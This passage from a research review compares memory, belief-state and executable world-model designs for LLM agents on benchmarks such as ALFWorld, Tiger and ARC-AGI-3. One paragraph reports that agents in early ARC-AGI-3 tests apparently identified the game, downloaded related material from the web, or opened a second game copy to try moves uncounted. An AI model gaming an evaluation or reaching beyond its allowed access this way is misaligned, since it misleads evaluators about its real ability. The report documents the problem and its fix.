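In clean-and-place tasks, hiding the flags that showed which objects were clean lowered the success rate from 73% to 4%. The agent found the object and cleaned it repeatedly until it ran out of steps.

How often the agent mentioned a field was a poor guide to its importance. In ALFWorld, the target and goal fields accounted for 23% of the agent's references to its state, the most of any group, but hiding them did no harm because the task instruction already states the goal. The progress fields accounted for only 2%, but hiding them did the most damage. The search had therefore left some redundant text in the state, even though it rewards shorter states.

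### Where the search fell short

For forces and for placing two objects, the search returned programs of 18 and 10 lines, respectively, that store the last 40 steps. They made the prompt 5% longer for forces and 7% shorter for two objects. These results don't rule out a compact state for either task, especially as the ScienceWorld searches ran for only five rounds. Tracking two objects of the same kind may be harder to program than tracking one.

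The need for a separate program for each task family is a larger limitation. The patterns depend on the exact wording of a game's replies, and someone has to sort the tasks into families and collect training episodes for each. Within a family, the programs carried over to new rooms. In ALFWorld, they scored 1.5 points higher than the full history in rooms of the kind seen in training and 1.5 points lower in unseen rooms, and neither difference was significant. They also worked with another model, Qwen-3.5-397B, which scored 1.5 points lower with them than with the full history (interval −5.9 to +2.5).

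In *M★*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar search to write programs that store and look up experience from past episodes, and tested whether those programs carry over between kinds of task. The searches covered ALFWorld, questions about long conversations, and health, legal and financial questions. On each of three target tasks, the program written for that task beat those borrowed from other tasks, and five of the six borrowed programs did worse than a simple generic one. They found that the search often copied phrases from the training data into the code, which helps on the original task but limits transfer.

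### Training a model to judge its progress

Chittepu and colleagues search for the right state without changing the agent. *PABU* uses a fixed layout for the state and trains the agent to fill it in. The prompt contains the task, the current subgoal, the latest observation, any observations the agent chose to save, the available actions, and the actions it has already tried for this subgoal. The paper calls this a belief state, although it contains no probabilities.

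In a sample step, the agent has to clean a knife and put it on the dining table. The subgoal is "find the knife". The agent has tried seven actions at one drawer and three cabinets, and the last cabinet contains only a dish sponge. In a single call, the model saves nothing, keeps the subgoal and chooses to go to the dining table. The harness then adds that action to the list of attempts.

The training data are recordings of successful episodes. For ALFWorld, a larger model marks the critical actions, those without which the task would fail, and writes a subgoal for each. The training loss is

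$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log P(\text{save}_i, \text{subgoal}_i, \text{target}_i \mid \text{state}_i)$$

where the sum runs over the steps of the recordings. From the state at each step, the model learns to predict whether to save the observation, what the subgoal is and which action to take. The target is the recorded action if that action is critical, and otherwise the next critical one. If the player in a recording searched three empty drawers before finding a knife on the counter, the model learns to go straight to the counter. It can't see the knife from the drawers, so what it learns is probably where knives usually are.

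An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way completed 81.0% of tasks across eight environments, compared with 65.4% for ATLAS, the best earlier model trained on the same collection of recordings. The difference is 15.6 points, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 23.9%. The overall figures evidently give more weight to environments with more tasks, since a plain average of the eight scores is 70% for PABU and 62% for ATLAS. PABU did much worse than ATLAS at answering weather questions with tools (35% against 60%). Its largest gain was in ScienceWorld (85.5% against 42.0%), but some of that gain may come from the labels, because the progress labels there came partly from the game's own reward signals and people helped to mark the critical actions.

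An experiment in ALFWorld, with a 1-billion-parameter model, separates the effect of the training targets from that of the state.

| Training target | What the agent reads | Success (%) | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every recorded action | Full history | 48.5 | 1.67 million |
| Critical actions only | Full history | 80.5 | 1.39 million |
| Other actions replaced by the next critical one | Full history | 84.5 | 1.02 million |
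| Same | PABU's state | 90.0 | 0.50 million |

Success rose by 41.5 points from the first row to the last. Better training targets added 36 of those points while the agent still read its full history. The compact state added the other 5.5 points and halved the input, but the model wrote about 70% more output because it had to update the state.

The paper also retrained the small model without parts of the state. Without the list of tried actions, success fell from 89.5% to 75.0% in ALFWorld and from 40% to zero in Wordle, a word-guessing game in which the agent must remember its earlier guesses. Without the list of available actions, success fell from 76.5% to 34.5% in ScienceWorld. Saved observations were essential in Wordle, where the hints from earlier guesses are the only evidence, but removing saved observations made almost no difference in ALFWorld and slightly improved success in BabyAI,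 from 88% to 92%.

### Rules in code or updates in text

A program always produces the same state from the same events, but a model that rewrites a summary can word it differently each time, and each new version builds on the last. Min and colleagues tested how this affects an agent's next action, using MiniMax-M3 and OpenClaw's summary prompt. They sampled that action many times with the agent's full log, then with three shorter prompts, and measured how much each set of choices differed from the choices made with the full log.

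| Prompt | Distance from choices with the full log |
|---|---|
| Old summary plus the new steps word for word | 0.149 |
| Summary updated to include the new steps | 0.233 |
| Old summary without the new steps | 0.289 |

The result with the updated summary fell 60% of the way from the result with the new steps kept to the result with them left out. Either the summary omitted or garbled information, or the agent did not use it properly, and the experiment doesn't show which. The agent also made more failed calls right after a summary.

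Such errors make an agent less consistent. With ACON's instructions from step 3, MiniMax-M3 solved 80% of AppWorld tasks in at least one of two runs but only 45% in both. With the full log, it solved 94% in at least one run and 77% in both. In Chittepu and colleagues' tests, success varied slightly less across runs with the programs than with the full history (a standard deviation of 0.7 points against 1.0), but three runs are too few to conclude much from this difference. The two experiments use different tasks and measures, so they don't directly compare code with text.

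A program can still make mistakes, and it will repeat them whenever the same case arises. If a game printed "You are now at the fridge" instead of "You arrive at the fridge", the program's pattern would not match and the recorded location would stay out of date. A language model could interpret either sentence. It could also save a kind of fact that nobody had planned for, such as a warning on a label. A program could do so only if it had a suitable field or kept some raw text.

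PABU divides this work between the harness and the model. The harness keeps the list of tried actions, so the model can't introduce errors into it. The model decides when a subgoal is complete, which would be hard to write as a rule for eight different environments. That decision is the weak point, because if the model moves on too early, the harness starts a new list of attempts and the agent may go back to the same cabinets.

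## Does it help to record uncertainty?

PABU's compact state contains no probabilities, and neither do the maps, graphs and summaries that most agents keep. Suppose the table for the three-room house has the entry "brass key: in the drawer". The entry looks the same whether the agent saw the key there a moment ago, saw it forty steps ago in a house where other people move things, or guessed because keys are often in drawers. A cabinet with no recorded contents may be empty or unsearched, as in a knowledge graph. If the key is equally likely to be in the drawer or the cabinet, a table with one slot for its location can record only one of them.

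A few extra fields fix some of this. A program can mark each place as searched or not, as Chittepu and colleagues' programs do, and note the step of each sighting. But these fields don't show how reliable an entry is, and the agent's best next action can depend on that.

The Tiger problem, a standard test that goes back to Kaelbling and colleagues, shows why recording uncertainty can help. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Each time the agent listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Listening loses 1 point, opening the safe door earns 10 and opening the tiger's door loses 100. If the agent's chosen door is safe with probability $p$, opening it earns $10p - 100(1-p) = 110p - 100$ points on average.

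| What the agent has heard | Chance that the right-hand door is safe | Value of opening it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | −45 |
| Tiger on the left, once | 85% | −6.5 |
| Tiger on the left, twice | 97% | +6.7 |

The note "tiger: left" fits both of the last two rows, but the agent should listen again after one reading, while after two it can expect to profit from opening the right-hand door.

### Software that does the arithmetic

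Chattopadhayay and Halder tested their Belief-State Engine on Tiger with GPT-4o. The engine uses software to do the Bayes update for the language model. They compared it with an agent that saw only the latest observation and an agent that kept a summary of its beliefs in its own words. All three played the same 40 episodes, each beginning with one reading.

| | Latest observation only | Beliefs in its own words | Exact probabilities |
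|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the safe door | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Times it listened, on average | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Average score | −12.0 | −12.0 | +3.1 |

The first two agents opened a door immediately in every episode, while the third usually waited for more evidence. The size of the gain is uncertain, though. When Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the same agent on 25 episodes for another comparison, it found the safe door 84% of the time and averaged −9.2.

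Neither competing agent in the experiment read its interaction history. The abstract lists ReAct, which does, among the baselines, but according to the results section it was not run because of the budget. The experiment therefore shows that an agent does better with exact probabilities than with a single observation or a loose summary, but not whether it does better than with a log of past observations such as "heard left, heard left".

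In the second task, the agent attacks a network of six machines, each either vulnerable or hardened. A scan gives the wrong answer 10% to 15% of the time, a successful attack earns 20 points and a failed one loses 5. The exact probabilities gave no clear advantage. The agent averaged −2.8 points with them, −5.4 with only the latest observation and +7.9 with beliefs written in its own words, and the margins of error overlap heavily. One possible reason is that the engine's table lists a probability for each of the 64 combinations of vulnerable and hardened machines, so the model has to add up 32 of them to find how likely one particular machine is to be vulnerable.

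Without the engine's observation step, the Tiger agent's belief stayed at 50–50, and the agent was still listening when time ran out in 23 of 25 episodes. Dropping the prediction step did no clear harm in either task, but neither task could have shown harm, because the tiger stays put while the agent listens and the network simulator had only a placeholder for changes to the machines. The experiments therefore don't test what happens when an old observation goes out of date.

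### When the probabilities are wrong

The engine's transition and observation probabilities, including the 85%, come from the environment's specification. Chattopadhayay and Halder write that no guarantee holds if the model is wrong, but they did not test a wrong model. They planned a run with wrong starting beliefs but left it out.

In Tiger, overstating the accuracy of listening does much more harm than understating it. If the engine assumes that listening is 97% accurate, it reports 97% confidence in the tiger's location after a single reading. The agent then opens a door with an expected reward of +6.7 under that assumption, when the true value is −6.5. If the engine assumes 70% instead, the agent waits until it has heard the tiger at least three more times on one side than on the other, which lowers its score by a few points. The engine flags observations that are impossible under its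 model, but neither mistake would trigger that alarm.

In most environments nobody has these numbers to begin with. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, have a language model propose them as code. Their method, Pinductor, works in four stages:

1. The model (Qwen 3.6 Plus) reads a task description, the fields that make up a state and some recorded episodes, ten for most tasks. The recordings don't include the hidden states. It writes programs for how the world starts, what actions do, what the agent will see and what it will earn.
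2. A particle filter tests the programs on the recordings. It keeps a collection of guesses about the hidden state, moves each guess forward with the transition program, and gives more weight to guesses whose predicted view resembles the real one.
3. The model receives the score, the worst mismatches and the cases on which its drafts disagree, and revises the code.
4. A conventional planner uses the best programs to choose actions. The model revises them again as new episodes come in.

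The weight in stage 2 is proportional to $e^{-d(\hat o, o)/\kappa}$, where $\hat o$ is the view the language model predicts, $o$ is the real view, $d$ is a hand-written measure of how much they differ, and $\kappa$ is the tolerance for near misses. The formula turns the model's prediction into probabilities.

In two small grid worlds, one with a wall of lava and one with four rooms, Pinductor won 83% and 80% of episodes after three episodes of its own. Programs drafted once and never revised won 8% and 5%. The same language model earned almost no reward when it chose actions directly from the episode's history. This last comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Pinductor's probabilities, because Pinductor also had the ten recordings and a search algorithm.

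In one block-stacking task, a gripper moves along three columns and sees only the stack in front of it. Pinductor won 60% of episodes. A rival method that sees the hidden states after each episode won 100%, and the correct model, run through Pinductor's own filter and planner, won 97%. Six and colleagues trace the learned model's failures to one wrong rule, which covers what happens when the gripper tries to move past the end of the row. The recordings came from an optimal player that never tried this, so the language model had to guess the rule, and further play did not reliably correct it. The result also depended on chance. When they sent the identical request fifty times, the language model returned an exactly correct program 36% of the time.

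Correct probabilities are not always enough for an agent to act well. On the smallest MineSweeper board, with 120 possible mine layouts, Pinductor won 67% of games. On the larger boards, with about 1.9 million and 150 billion layouts, even an agent using the true model won at most 3%, because the filter held only 80 guesses at the layout and the planner could look only a step or two ahead.

### Possible places and likely places

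A belief could help an agent because it lists what is still possible, or because it ranks the possibilities. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*. They wrote a tracker by hand for each of ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and BabyAI, and let the agent query it without using a step. In ALFWorld, the query "where is the mug" returns a ranked list of places with probabilities. The tracker starts with equal probability for every place where the game can put a mug. After each failed search, it sets the probability of the searched place to zero and rescales the rest.

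They argue that an agent needs to ask about the present as well as simulate the future. Their example is a driver who wants to change lanes and hasn't checked the blind spot. If a car is there one time in twenty, there is about a 60% chance that ten simulated lane changes will all go smoothly. Asking directly whether the blind spot is clear would show that the driver doesn't know, and the obvious next action is to look. The part of their system that deals with the future only warns the agent when an action is invalid, which is much more limited than this argument suggests.

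Every agent tested improved with both parts. The gains depended on how hard the task was for the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already solved nearly every task in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and became only slightly faster there, but it improved substantially in BabyAI.

To check whether the tracker was merely a better memory, Kumar and colleagues built a version that kept everything the agent had seen but, when asked about an object the agent had not found, returned only that it had not been observed. The full tracker consistently did better with both smaller models. However, part of its advantage comes from information about where the game can place each object, which is not in the agent's history. In one ALFWorld task, the egg was in the garbage can. Sonnet, with only the check for invalid actions, ran out of steps searching many places, including some where the game never puts eggs. With the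 tracker, it had a short list of possible places and found the egg.

Kumar and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the probabilities themselves. They changed ALFWorld so that some places were much more likely than others to hold the object, giving the $k$-th most likely place a weight of $1/k^{1.25}$. With ten possible places, the most likely one holds the object 42% of the time, and searching in order of probability takes 2.9 looks on average, against 5.5 in random order. One agent got the places with their probabilities, and another got the same places in random order without them. Both had solved about as many tasks by the end of the step budget, but the agent with the probabilities solved them sooner. Probabilities will therefore affect success mainly when steps are scarce or looking in the wrong place has serious consequences.

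### Degrees of confidence in words

A hand-written tracker needs a list of the possible states, and nobody can write that list for an open-ended environment. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model write its beliefs as sentences. One copy of a small model, the belief model, reads the goal, its previous beliefs and the new observation. It then writes short claims about where the agent is, where the exits lead, which objects matter, what the agent is carrying and how much progress it has made. Each claim carries one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. A second copy, the policy model, chooses the action using the goal, the claims and the latest observation, but not the history.

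Singh and colleagues train both copies together by reinforcement learning. The policy model earns 1 for completing the game and 0 otherwise. The belief model earns

$$f \cdot \tfrac{1}{4}\,(u + c + d + s)$$

where $f$ is zero for badly formatted output. The term $u$ measures how well the model has taken in the new observation and dropped stale claims, and $c$ measures how many claims match the simulator's true state. A larger language model judges both. The term $d$ rewards spreading the claims evenly over the seven labels, and $s$ rewards eventual success.

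The agents trained on TextWorld quests with two to four rooms and were then tested on larger quests and two other TextWorld games. The table gives the percentage of games completed. MEM1 is a 2025 method that trains an agent to keep a running summary.

| | Quest | Treasure | Cooking | Average, Qwen3-4B | Average, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, same success reward | 74.0 | 72.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 | 58.3 |
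| MEM1 | 61.5 | 63.5 | 10.0 | 45.0 | 37.3 |
| PABU | 82.2 | 73.5 | 32.5 | 62.7 | 59.5 |
| Agent-BRACE | 88.0 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 79.3 | 72.8 |
| – with two labels | 79.0 | 69.0 | 48.0 | 65.3 | 68.3 |
| – belief model frozen | 77.5 | 57.0 | 35.5 | 56.7 | 51.3 |
| – frozen, writing a plain summary | 61.5 | 36.0 | 38.5 | 45.3 | 39.4 |

Agent-BRACE beat the agent that read its full history by 5 points with Qwen3-4B (the first three number columns) and by 14.5 points with the weaker model, though the full-history agent did better in Cooking with Qwen3-4B. In ALFWorld the margin was under 3 points, and the best score was only 30.7%.

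It is hard to tell how much of this is due to uncertainty, because no version removes only uncertainty. Singh and colleagues attribute the 34-point drop in the last row to the loss of uncertainty, but that version also stopped training the belief model, which by itself lowered the score by 23 points. The plain summary scored 11 points lower than labelled claims from an equally frozen model (12 with Qwen2.5-3B), but it also lacked the division into separate claims. The two-label version, which can mark a claim only as confirmed or unknown, lost 14 points with Qwen3-4B and 4.5 with Qwen2.5-3B, so finer grades seem to help, by an amount that varies with the model.

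The belief model also got better training feedback than the other models, because the judge could compare its beliefs with the simulator's true state. When Singh and colleagues removed the judge's two rewards, Qwen3-4B averaged 75.3%, about one point above the agent with the full history.

### Is the stated confidence calibrated?

Confidence is calibrated if claims marked 75% likely turn out true about 75% of the time. An exact filter with the right model is calibrated automatically, but confidence that an agent states in words is not guaranteed to be.

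Singh and colleagues converted the labels into numbers, from 1 for "confirmed" through 0.5 for "possible" to 0 for "unknown". They then computed the Brier score, the average squared gap between that number and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false). It fell from 0.40 at the start of an episode to 0.28 by step 14, so the beliefs improved as evidence came in. But an agent that marked every claim as 50% likely would do better, scoring 0.25. The paper's text reports that the model scored below 0.25 throughout, but its own figures are above that.

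The strong labels were reliable. Claims marked "confirmed" were true at least 95% of the time, and those marked "almost certain" at least 91%. The errors came from claims marked "unknown", which were true 68% of the time early on and 54% later. Some of this error comes from scoring "unknown" as 0%, although the prompt defines it as having no evidence, which is closer to 50%. Counting it as 50% would cut the early error on those claims from 0.68 to 0.25. Training may also contribute, since a reward for using all seven labels evenly encourages the model to hedge claims it has good evidence for. The truth values are also less independent than they should be, because they come from the same judge that scored the model during training.

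Singh and colleagues consider underconfidence a safer error than overconfidence because an underconfident agent keeps gathering evidence. This is true in Tiger, where extra listening carries only a small penalty, but it would be less true for an agent with few steps left.

Labels also can't be combined the way probabilities can. In the example of the key and the three rooms, a failed look in A raised the probability of C. The belief model's instructions are to upgrade a claim that an observation confirms and replace one that it contradicts, but a failed look in A neither confirms nor contradicts the claim that the key is in C. An exact update raises the probability of C automatically, so in a small world with known probabilities there is little reason to leave the update to a language model. In an open world, the evidence supports the more modest use of words to separate what the agent has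 seen from what it is guessing.

### Confidence as a training signal

Liu and colleagues use uncertainty without having the agent write it down. Their agent reads a long text in chunks and rewrites a short memory after each. During training, they ask the model after every rewrite how far the task has got and what information is still missing, then measure how unsure the model is of each token in its own reply. They call the average the belief entropy, $H$, though it is the entropy of a reply and not of a distribution over states. The memory at each step earns

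$$0.5\,\sigma(-H) + r$$

where $r$ is the score of the final answer, between 0 and 1, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Since $H$ is never negative, the first term is at most 0.25, so a correct answer still counts for much more than a confident memory.

This reward was tested on questions that require combining several facts from texts of 7,000 to 3.5 million tokens. At nine of ten text lengths, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 1 to 5.5 points higher than one trained on the final answer alone. In WebShop, the reward raised the average score from 70.9 to 77.3.

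Liu and colleagues' usual question, about progress and missing information, gave an average accuracy of 81.2% across the eight lengths they compared. Asking for the answer itself gave 77.7%, below the 78.9% from training with no such reward. They suspect that rewarding confidence in an answer teaches the model to settle on one before it has the evidence. The usual question also measures only confidence. If a memory wrongly places the key in room C, the model could reply as confidently as it would with a correct memory, and only the final score would penalize the error.

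## Do coding agents do better when they write the world's rules as a program?

Pinductor, the method Six and colleagues tested, turned recorded episodes into code that predicts what a world will do. A coding agent can do this itself during a task because it has files, a command line and Python. It can write its current theory of the environment as a program, run the program to predict an action's effect, and correct it when the prediction is wrong. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, calls such a program an executable world model if the agent keeps and maintains it from turn to turn, which excludes scripts that are run once and thrown away.

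The idea predates today's coding agents. In 2024, WorldCoder, which Rodionov builds on, had a language model write a Python model of an environment from its interactions, revise the code whenever it failed to reproduce a recorded transition, and use it to plan. The programs that Chittepu and colleagues searched for mostly record what has already happened, whereas an executable world model also predicts what would happen next.

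### Replaying the past

In the three-room house, the agent would write a function that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state and the reply the game should print. It would then use the function in four ways:

1. Replay. The agent runs the six recorded actions through the program in order and compares each predicted reply with the real one.
2. Revise. If the program predicts that the chest opens at step 2, when the game replied that it was locked, the agent changes the rule. It then replays everything again, because the new rule may spoil a prediction that was right before.
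3. Plan. A search procedure tries sequences of actions inside the program until it finds one that opens the chest. These trials use no steps in the real game.
4. Act. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops if the game's reply differs from the prediction.

Replaying the record can show that a program is wrong, but not that it is right. The agent has not yet tried the key in the chest, so the record fits both a program in which the key opens the chest and one in which nothing ever does.

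*Memento 3* (2026) makes this point in terms of probabilities. In a deterministic world, each candidate program either reproduces the record or doesn't, so the evidence rules out the programs it contradicts and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged. The agent therefore needs another reason to choose among the remaining programs, and Rodionov's is simplicity. A program that only listed the six recorded replies would pass every replay but predict nothing new.

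### Scoring a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 suits this method because it hides the rules and the goal much more than the scene. (*Memento 3* mentions an exception, the last level of one game, where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings.) The benchmark also rewards planning before acting. If people playing for the first time needed $h$ actions to finish a level and the agent needed $a$, the agent's score for the level is

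$$\min\{1.15,\ (h/a)^2\}$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level gets 0.25, and an agent that never finishes the level gets zero. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that later levels count for more, in proportion to their number. An agent that efficiently finishes only the first of six levels therefore gets 1/21 of the game's points, or just under 5%. Relative human action efficiency is the average over all games, and 100% means that the agent at least matched the baseline. All ARC-AGI-3 scores below are on this scale.

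Only actions in the real game affect the score, so an agent can think for hours or try a million moves inside its own program without losing points.

People can solve every game, but *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best models scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures. Some models saw what an action did in one place but did not infer a general rule, some mistook the game for a familiar one, and some finished a level without learning anything they could use in the next. An explicit world model that the agent has to test against its whole record should help with the first and third failures.

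### A combined system

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tried all of these steps together in May. The agent, OpenAI's Codex, had to fill in empty templates for the rules, for rebuilding and drawing the state, and for a planner. One supplied program checked the rules against the recorded frames, and another carried out plans and stopped at the first wrong prediction. A script outside the agent restarted lost levels and repeatedly prompted the agent to simplify its code.

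Each agent played each of the 25 public games once, from an empty workspace. The GPT-5.5 agent completed 15 games and scored 58.1%, while the GPT-5.4 agent completed eight and scored 41.3%. There was no comparison agent without the program, so the results could not show which part of the system mattered.

Rodionov also found that earlier versions of the test had let agents get information they weren't meant to have. One agent appears to have worked out which game it was playing and downloaded related material from the web, and another seems to have opened a second copy of the game to try out moves without having them count. Simpler agents, with fewer instructions about how to work, were more likely to do this, which would favour them in a comparison with more elaborate agents. Rodionov discarded the affected results, removed the names of the game and the benchmark from everything the agent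 could read, and cut off its web access.

### Four versions of one agent

The July study takes the combined system apart. All four versions use Codex with the same files, command line, Python and controlling script:

- The text version must keep a written description of how the game works. It may write scripts for its own use but doesn't have to maintain a simulator.
- The executable version must also keep a program that simulates the game, and code for planning with it. The agent decides how to organise them.
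- The simplification version adds prompts between levels. From the second level on, there are usually four in a row, which ask the agent to merge special cases into shared rules and tidy the planner.
- The replay version adds templates and checking programs. One program replays every recorded attempt since level 1 and requires the simulated picture to match the real one in all 4,096 cells after every move. Another checks that the planner can solve the finished levels inside the simulation.

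Rodionov ran each version with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two settings for how much the model reasons before it replies. The table gives the score and, in brackets, the token use in millions of output tokens. An input token counts as a sixth of an output token, or a sixtieth if it comes from the cache.

| | Text | Executable | Simplification | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 34.2 (81) | 33.5 (66) | 30.6 (127) | 39.2 (148) |
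| GPT-5.4, extra-high | 40.7 (98) | 44.7 (104) | 53.1 (177) | 53.7 (204) |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 58.9 (63) | 51.2 (54) | 58.4 (138) | 65.6 (205) |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high | 72.5 (68) | 69.7 (74) | 73.1 (163) | 74.8 (222) |

Requiring a program did not help by itself. The text version scored higher than the executable version in both GPT-5.5 rows, and the two scored about the same with GPT-5.4 at high effort. Rodionov suggests that building a simulator took effort away from playing the game. The simplification prompts raised the executable version's score by 3 to 8 points in three rows. They lowered it in the row with the weakest model and setting, where the agent may have been reorganising a theory it had not yet got right.

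The replay version came first in every row, though sometimes by less than a point. If all four versions were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 256, so replay checking probably helps. Part of the gain may come from the templates and helper programs, which no other version had, and Rodionov did not test replay checks without the simplification prompts.

The checks made the replay version cost 1.8 to 3.3 times as much as the text version, and spending the money on more reasoning worked better. With GPT-5.5, the text version at extra-high effort scored 72.5 at a cost of 68 million, while the replay version at high effort scored 65.6 at a cost of 205 million. The same was true of GPT-5.4, by a narrower margin. Averaged over the four versions, scores rose from 34 in the top row to 73 in the bottom row, while the best and worst versions within a row were 5 to 14 points apart.

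Each of these figures comes from a single run of 25 games, and one game can move the average by up to four points. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the replay version finished only one level of a game on which the text version scored 91. That lowered its average by more than three points, more than its lead over the text version in that row. In a run that Rodionov discarded after a computer restarted, the replay agent took 1,008 actions on a level that takes people 61.

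A later version of the replay agent had a prompt for such cases. If the agent lost a level after using more than 50 extra actions, the script prompted it to consider what it might have overlooked and make a different plan. The score with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort rose from 74.8 to 82.0. Rodionov sped up the game software at the same time, so the prompt may not account for the whole increase.

### Stopping when the program is wrong

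*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from programs. In its harness of the same name, the agent writes the game's rules as code. The harness replays the full history through this program on request and uses standard algorithms to search for plans within it. It also compares the result of every real action with the program's prediction and discards the rest of the plan at the first mismatch.

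The table compares Schema with Claude Code and Codex, the ordinary coding harnesses of the same models, on the 25 public games. The last column adds Rodionov's text version, which Rodionov later ran with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | Ordinary coding harness | Schema | Rodionov's text version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4 | 86.1 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3 | 96.7 | 96.0 |
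| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7 | 99.2 | – |

Schema scored 34 to 41 points higher than the ordinary harnesses. But Rodionov's agent, which was not required to write a program, scored about the same as Schema with the same model. The two groups used different software and limits, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, the similar scores suggest that much of Schema's lead could come from instructions and control that would also work with a written description of the rules.

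To see which parts mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took people the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9 |
| No replay of the history | 62.3 |
| No search for plans inside the program | 59.2 |
| Prose in place of the program | 58.8 |
| No check on each action | 52.4 |

The agent that had a program but ran its plans without checking them scored lowest, below the agent with only prose. In one game, the agent has to refuel on the way to the goal, and each refuelling station works only once. Its program treated the stations as reusable. Without the check, the agent carried on for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of its actions came after its program had made a mistake in the same plan.

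That may explain part of the disagreement with Rodionov. The July replay agent had a program for stopping a plan at the first mismatch, but its prompts never mentioned it, and the executable version had no such program. With only ten games, though, one game can move Schema's average by ten points, so the order of the lower four rows is uncertain.

Individual levels show how the program, search and replay can each help. In one level, the agent has to move and rotate pieces so that their connectors meet. The prose agent kept reconsidering how connectors work and took 1,219 actions, while the agent with a program listed the possible arrangements and took 279. In another level, the program passed all 252 replay checks, but an agent that could not search inside it worked out the route itself and took 233 actions instead of 65. Without replay, one agent changed its program to fit the current level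 and did not notice that the share of its history the program could reproduce had fallen from 98% to 65%.

### NVIDIA's agents and their memory

NVIDIA's experiment separates the instructions for building a world model from the system that stores what the agent learns. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) reduces an earlier system, in which six specialised agents shared one executable model, to a single agent with 50 lines of instructions. The agent must write one function that reduces the picture to the few facts that drive the game and another that predicts an action's effect. It compares predictions with results every turn and searches for plans once it judges the program reliable.

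The agent also had a long-term memory that it could save notes to and search later. Before every turn, the harness added saved notes that seemed related to recent events. Between tasks, or when the agent was idle, a separate process merged duplicates and archived facts that newer ones had replaced.

Furgale and colleagues ran four sets of the 25 public games, with two hours for each set.

| Instructions | Storage | Model | Score |
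|---|---|---|---|
| Build a world model | Memory system | GPT-5.5 | 50.2 |
| Form and test hypotheses | Memory system | GPT-5.5 | 41.7 |
| Build a world model | Plain text files | GPT-5.5 | 38.4 |
| Build a world model | Memory system | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.1 |

With the same memory system, the world-model instructions added 8.5 points over the hypothesis-driven ones. Replacing the memory system with plain files lowered the world-model agent's score by 11.8 points, to slightly below that of the agent with a memory system but no instruction to write a simulator. How the agent stored its knowledge therefore mattered at least as much as whether it had to turn that knowledge into code. The paper has no run with hypothesis-driven instructions and plain files, and each row is again a single run. Changing the model had a far larger effect than either, at 35 points.

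The two-hour limit may also have affected the result. Rodionov's games took a median of nearly four and a half hours, and writing and debugging a simulator takes time that an agent under a deadline could spend playing. Even so, the NVIDIA agents maintained working model code in 22 of the 25 games. In one of those games, the agent ran twenty real frames through its code to confirm that a stored 42-action plan was still on track, and it completed all six levels.

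GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in ARC Prize's own test, and Furgale and colleagues credit the harness with the sixfold increase to 85.1%. Some of that effect needs no world model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that let the model keep its earlier reasoning between calls and condense long conversations. With both enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level in the official test.

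### Do stronger models still need the program?

Rodionov repeated the comparison between text and replay with GPT-5.6 Sol, using a slightly improved harness for both.

| GPT-5.6 Sol | Score | Unsolved levels (of 183) | Actions | Cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, extra-high effort | 92.3 | 5 | – | 32 |
| Replay, extra-high effort | 99.0 | 0 | 8,347 | 91 |
| Text, maximum effort | 96.0 | 0 | 10,111 | 31 |
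| Replay, maximum effort | 98.8 | 0 | 7,758 | 103 |
| Human baseline | 100 | 0 | 17,135 | – |

At maximum effort, the agent with only a written description finished every level and used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. It scored below 100 because levels are scored separately and it was slower than people on some. Rodionov concludes that a capable enough agent does not need a persistent program, simplification prompts or replay checks to complete the public games efficiently.

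From the weakest model and setting to the strongest, the replay version led the text version by 5, 13, 7, 2, 7 and 3 points, so its lead did not shrink steadily as models improved. The last two leads are small partly because the text version missed few points. With the two older models, replay checking recovered between 8% and 22% of the points that the text version missed. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it recovered 87% at extra-high effort and 69% at maximum. Stronger models no longer need the program to finish the public games, but it still saves actions. That saving might justify three times the computation when every action is a laboratory experiment, but probably not when the agent can freely undo its mistakes.

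*Schema* also tests a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on different games. These are the text puzzles of DiG-bench, which have hidden rules and in which a wrong guess can lose the player a life. With a basic harness, the model won 11 of the 21 public games at medium reasoning effort, 16 at high and 19 at maximum. With the Schema harness, it won 19, 20 and 21, so Schema's advantage shrank from eight games to two as the model reasoned more. Schema also cost about 15% less per completed level, whereas Rodionov found that replay checks raised costs. However, the basic harness had no coding tools, so the gains may come from being able to run code at all rather than from writing the rules as a program.

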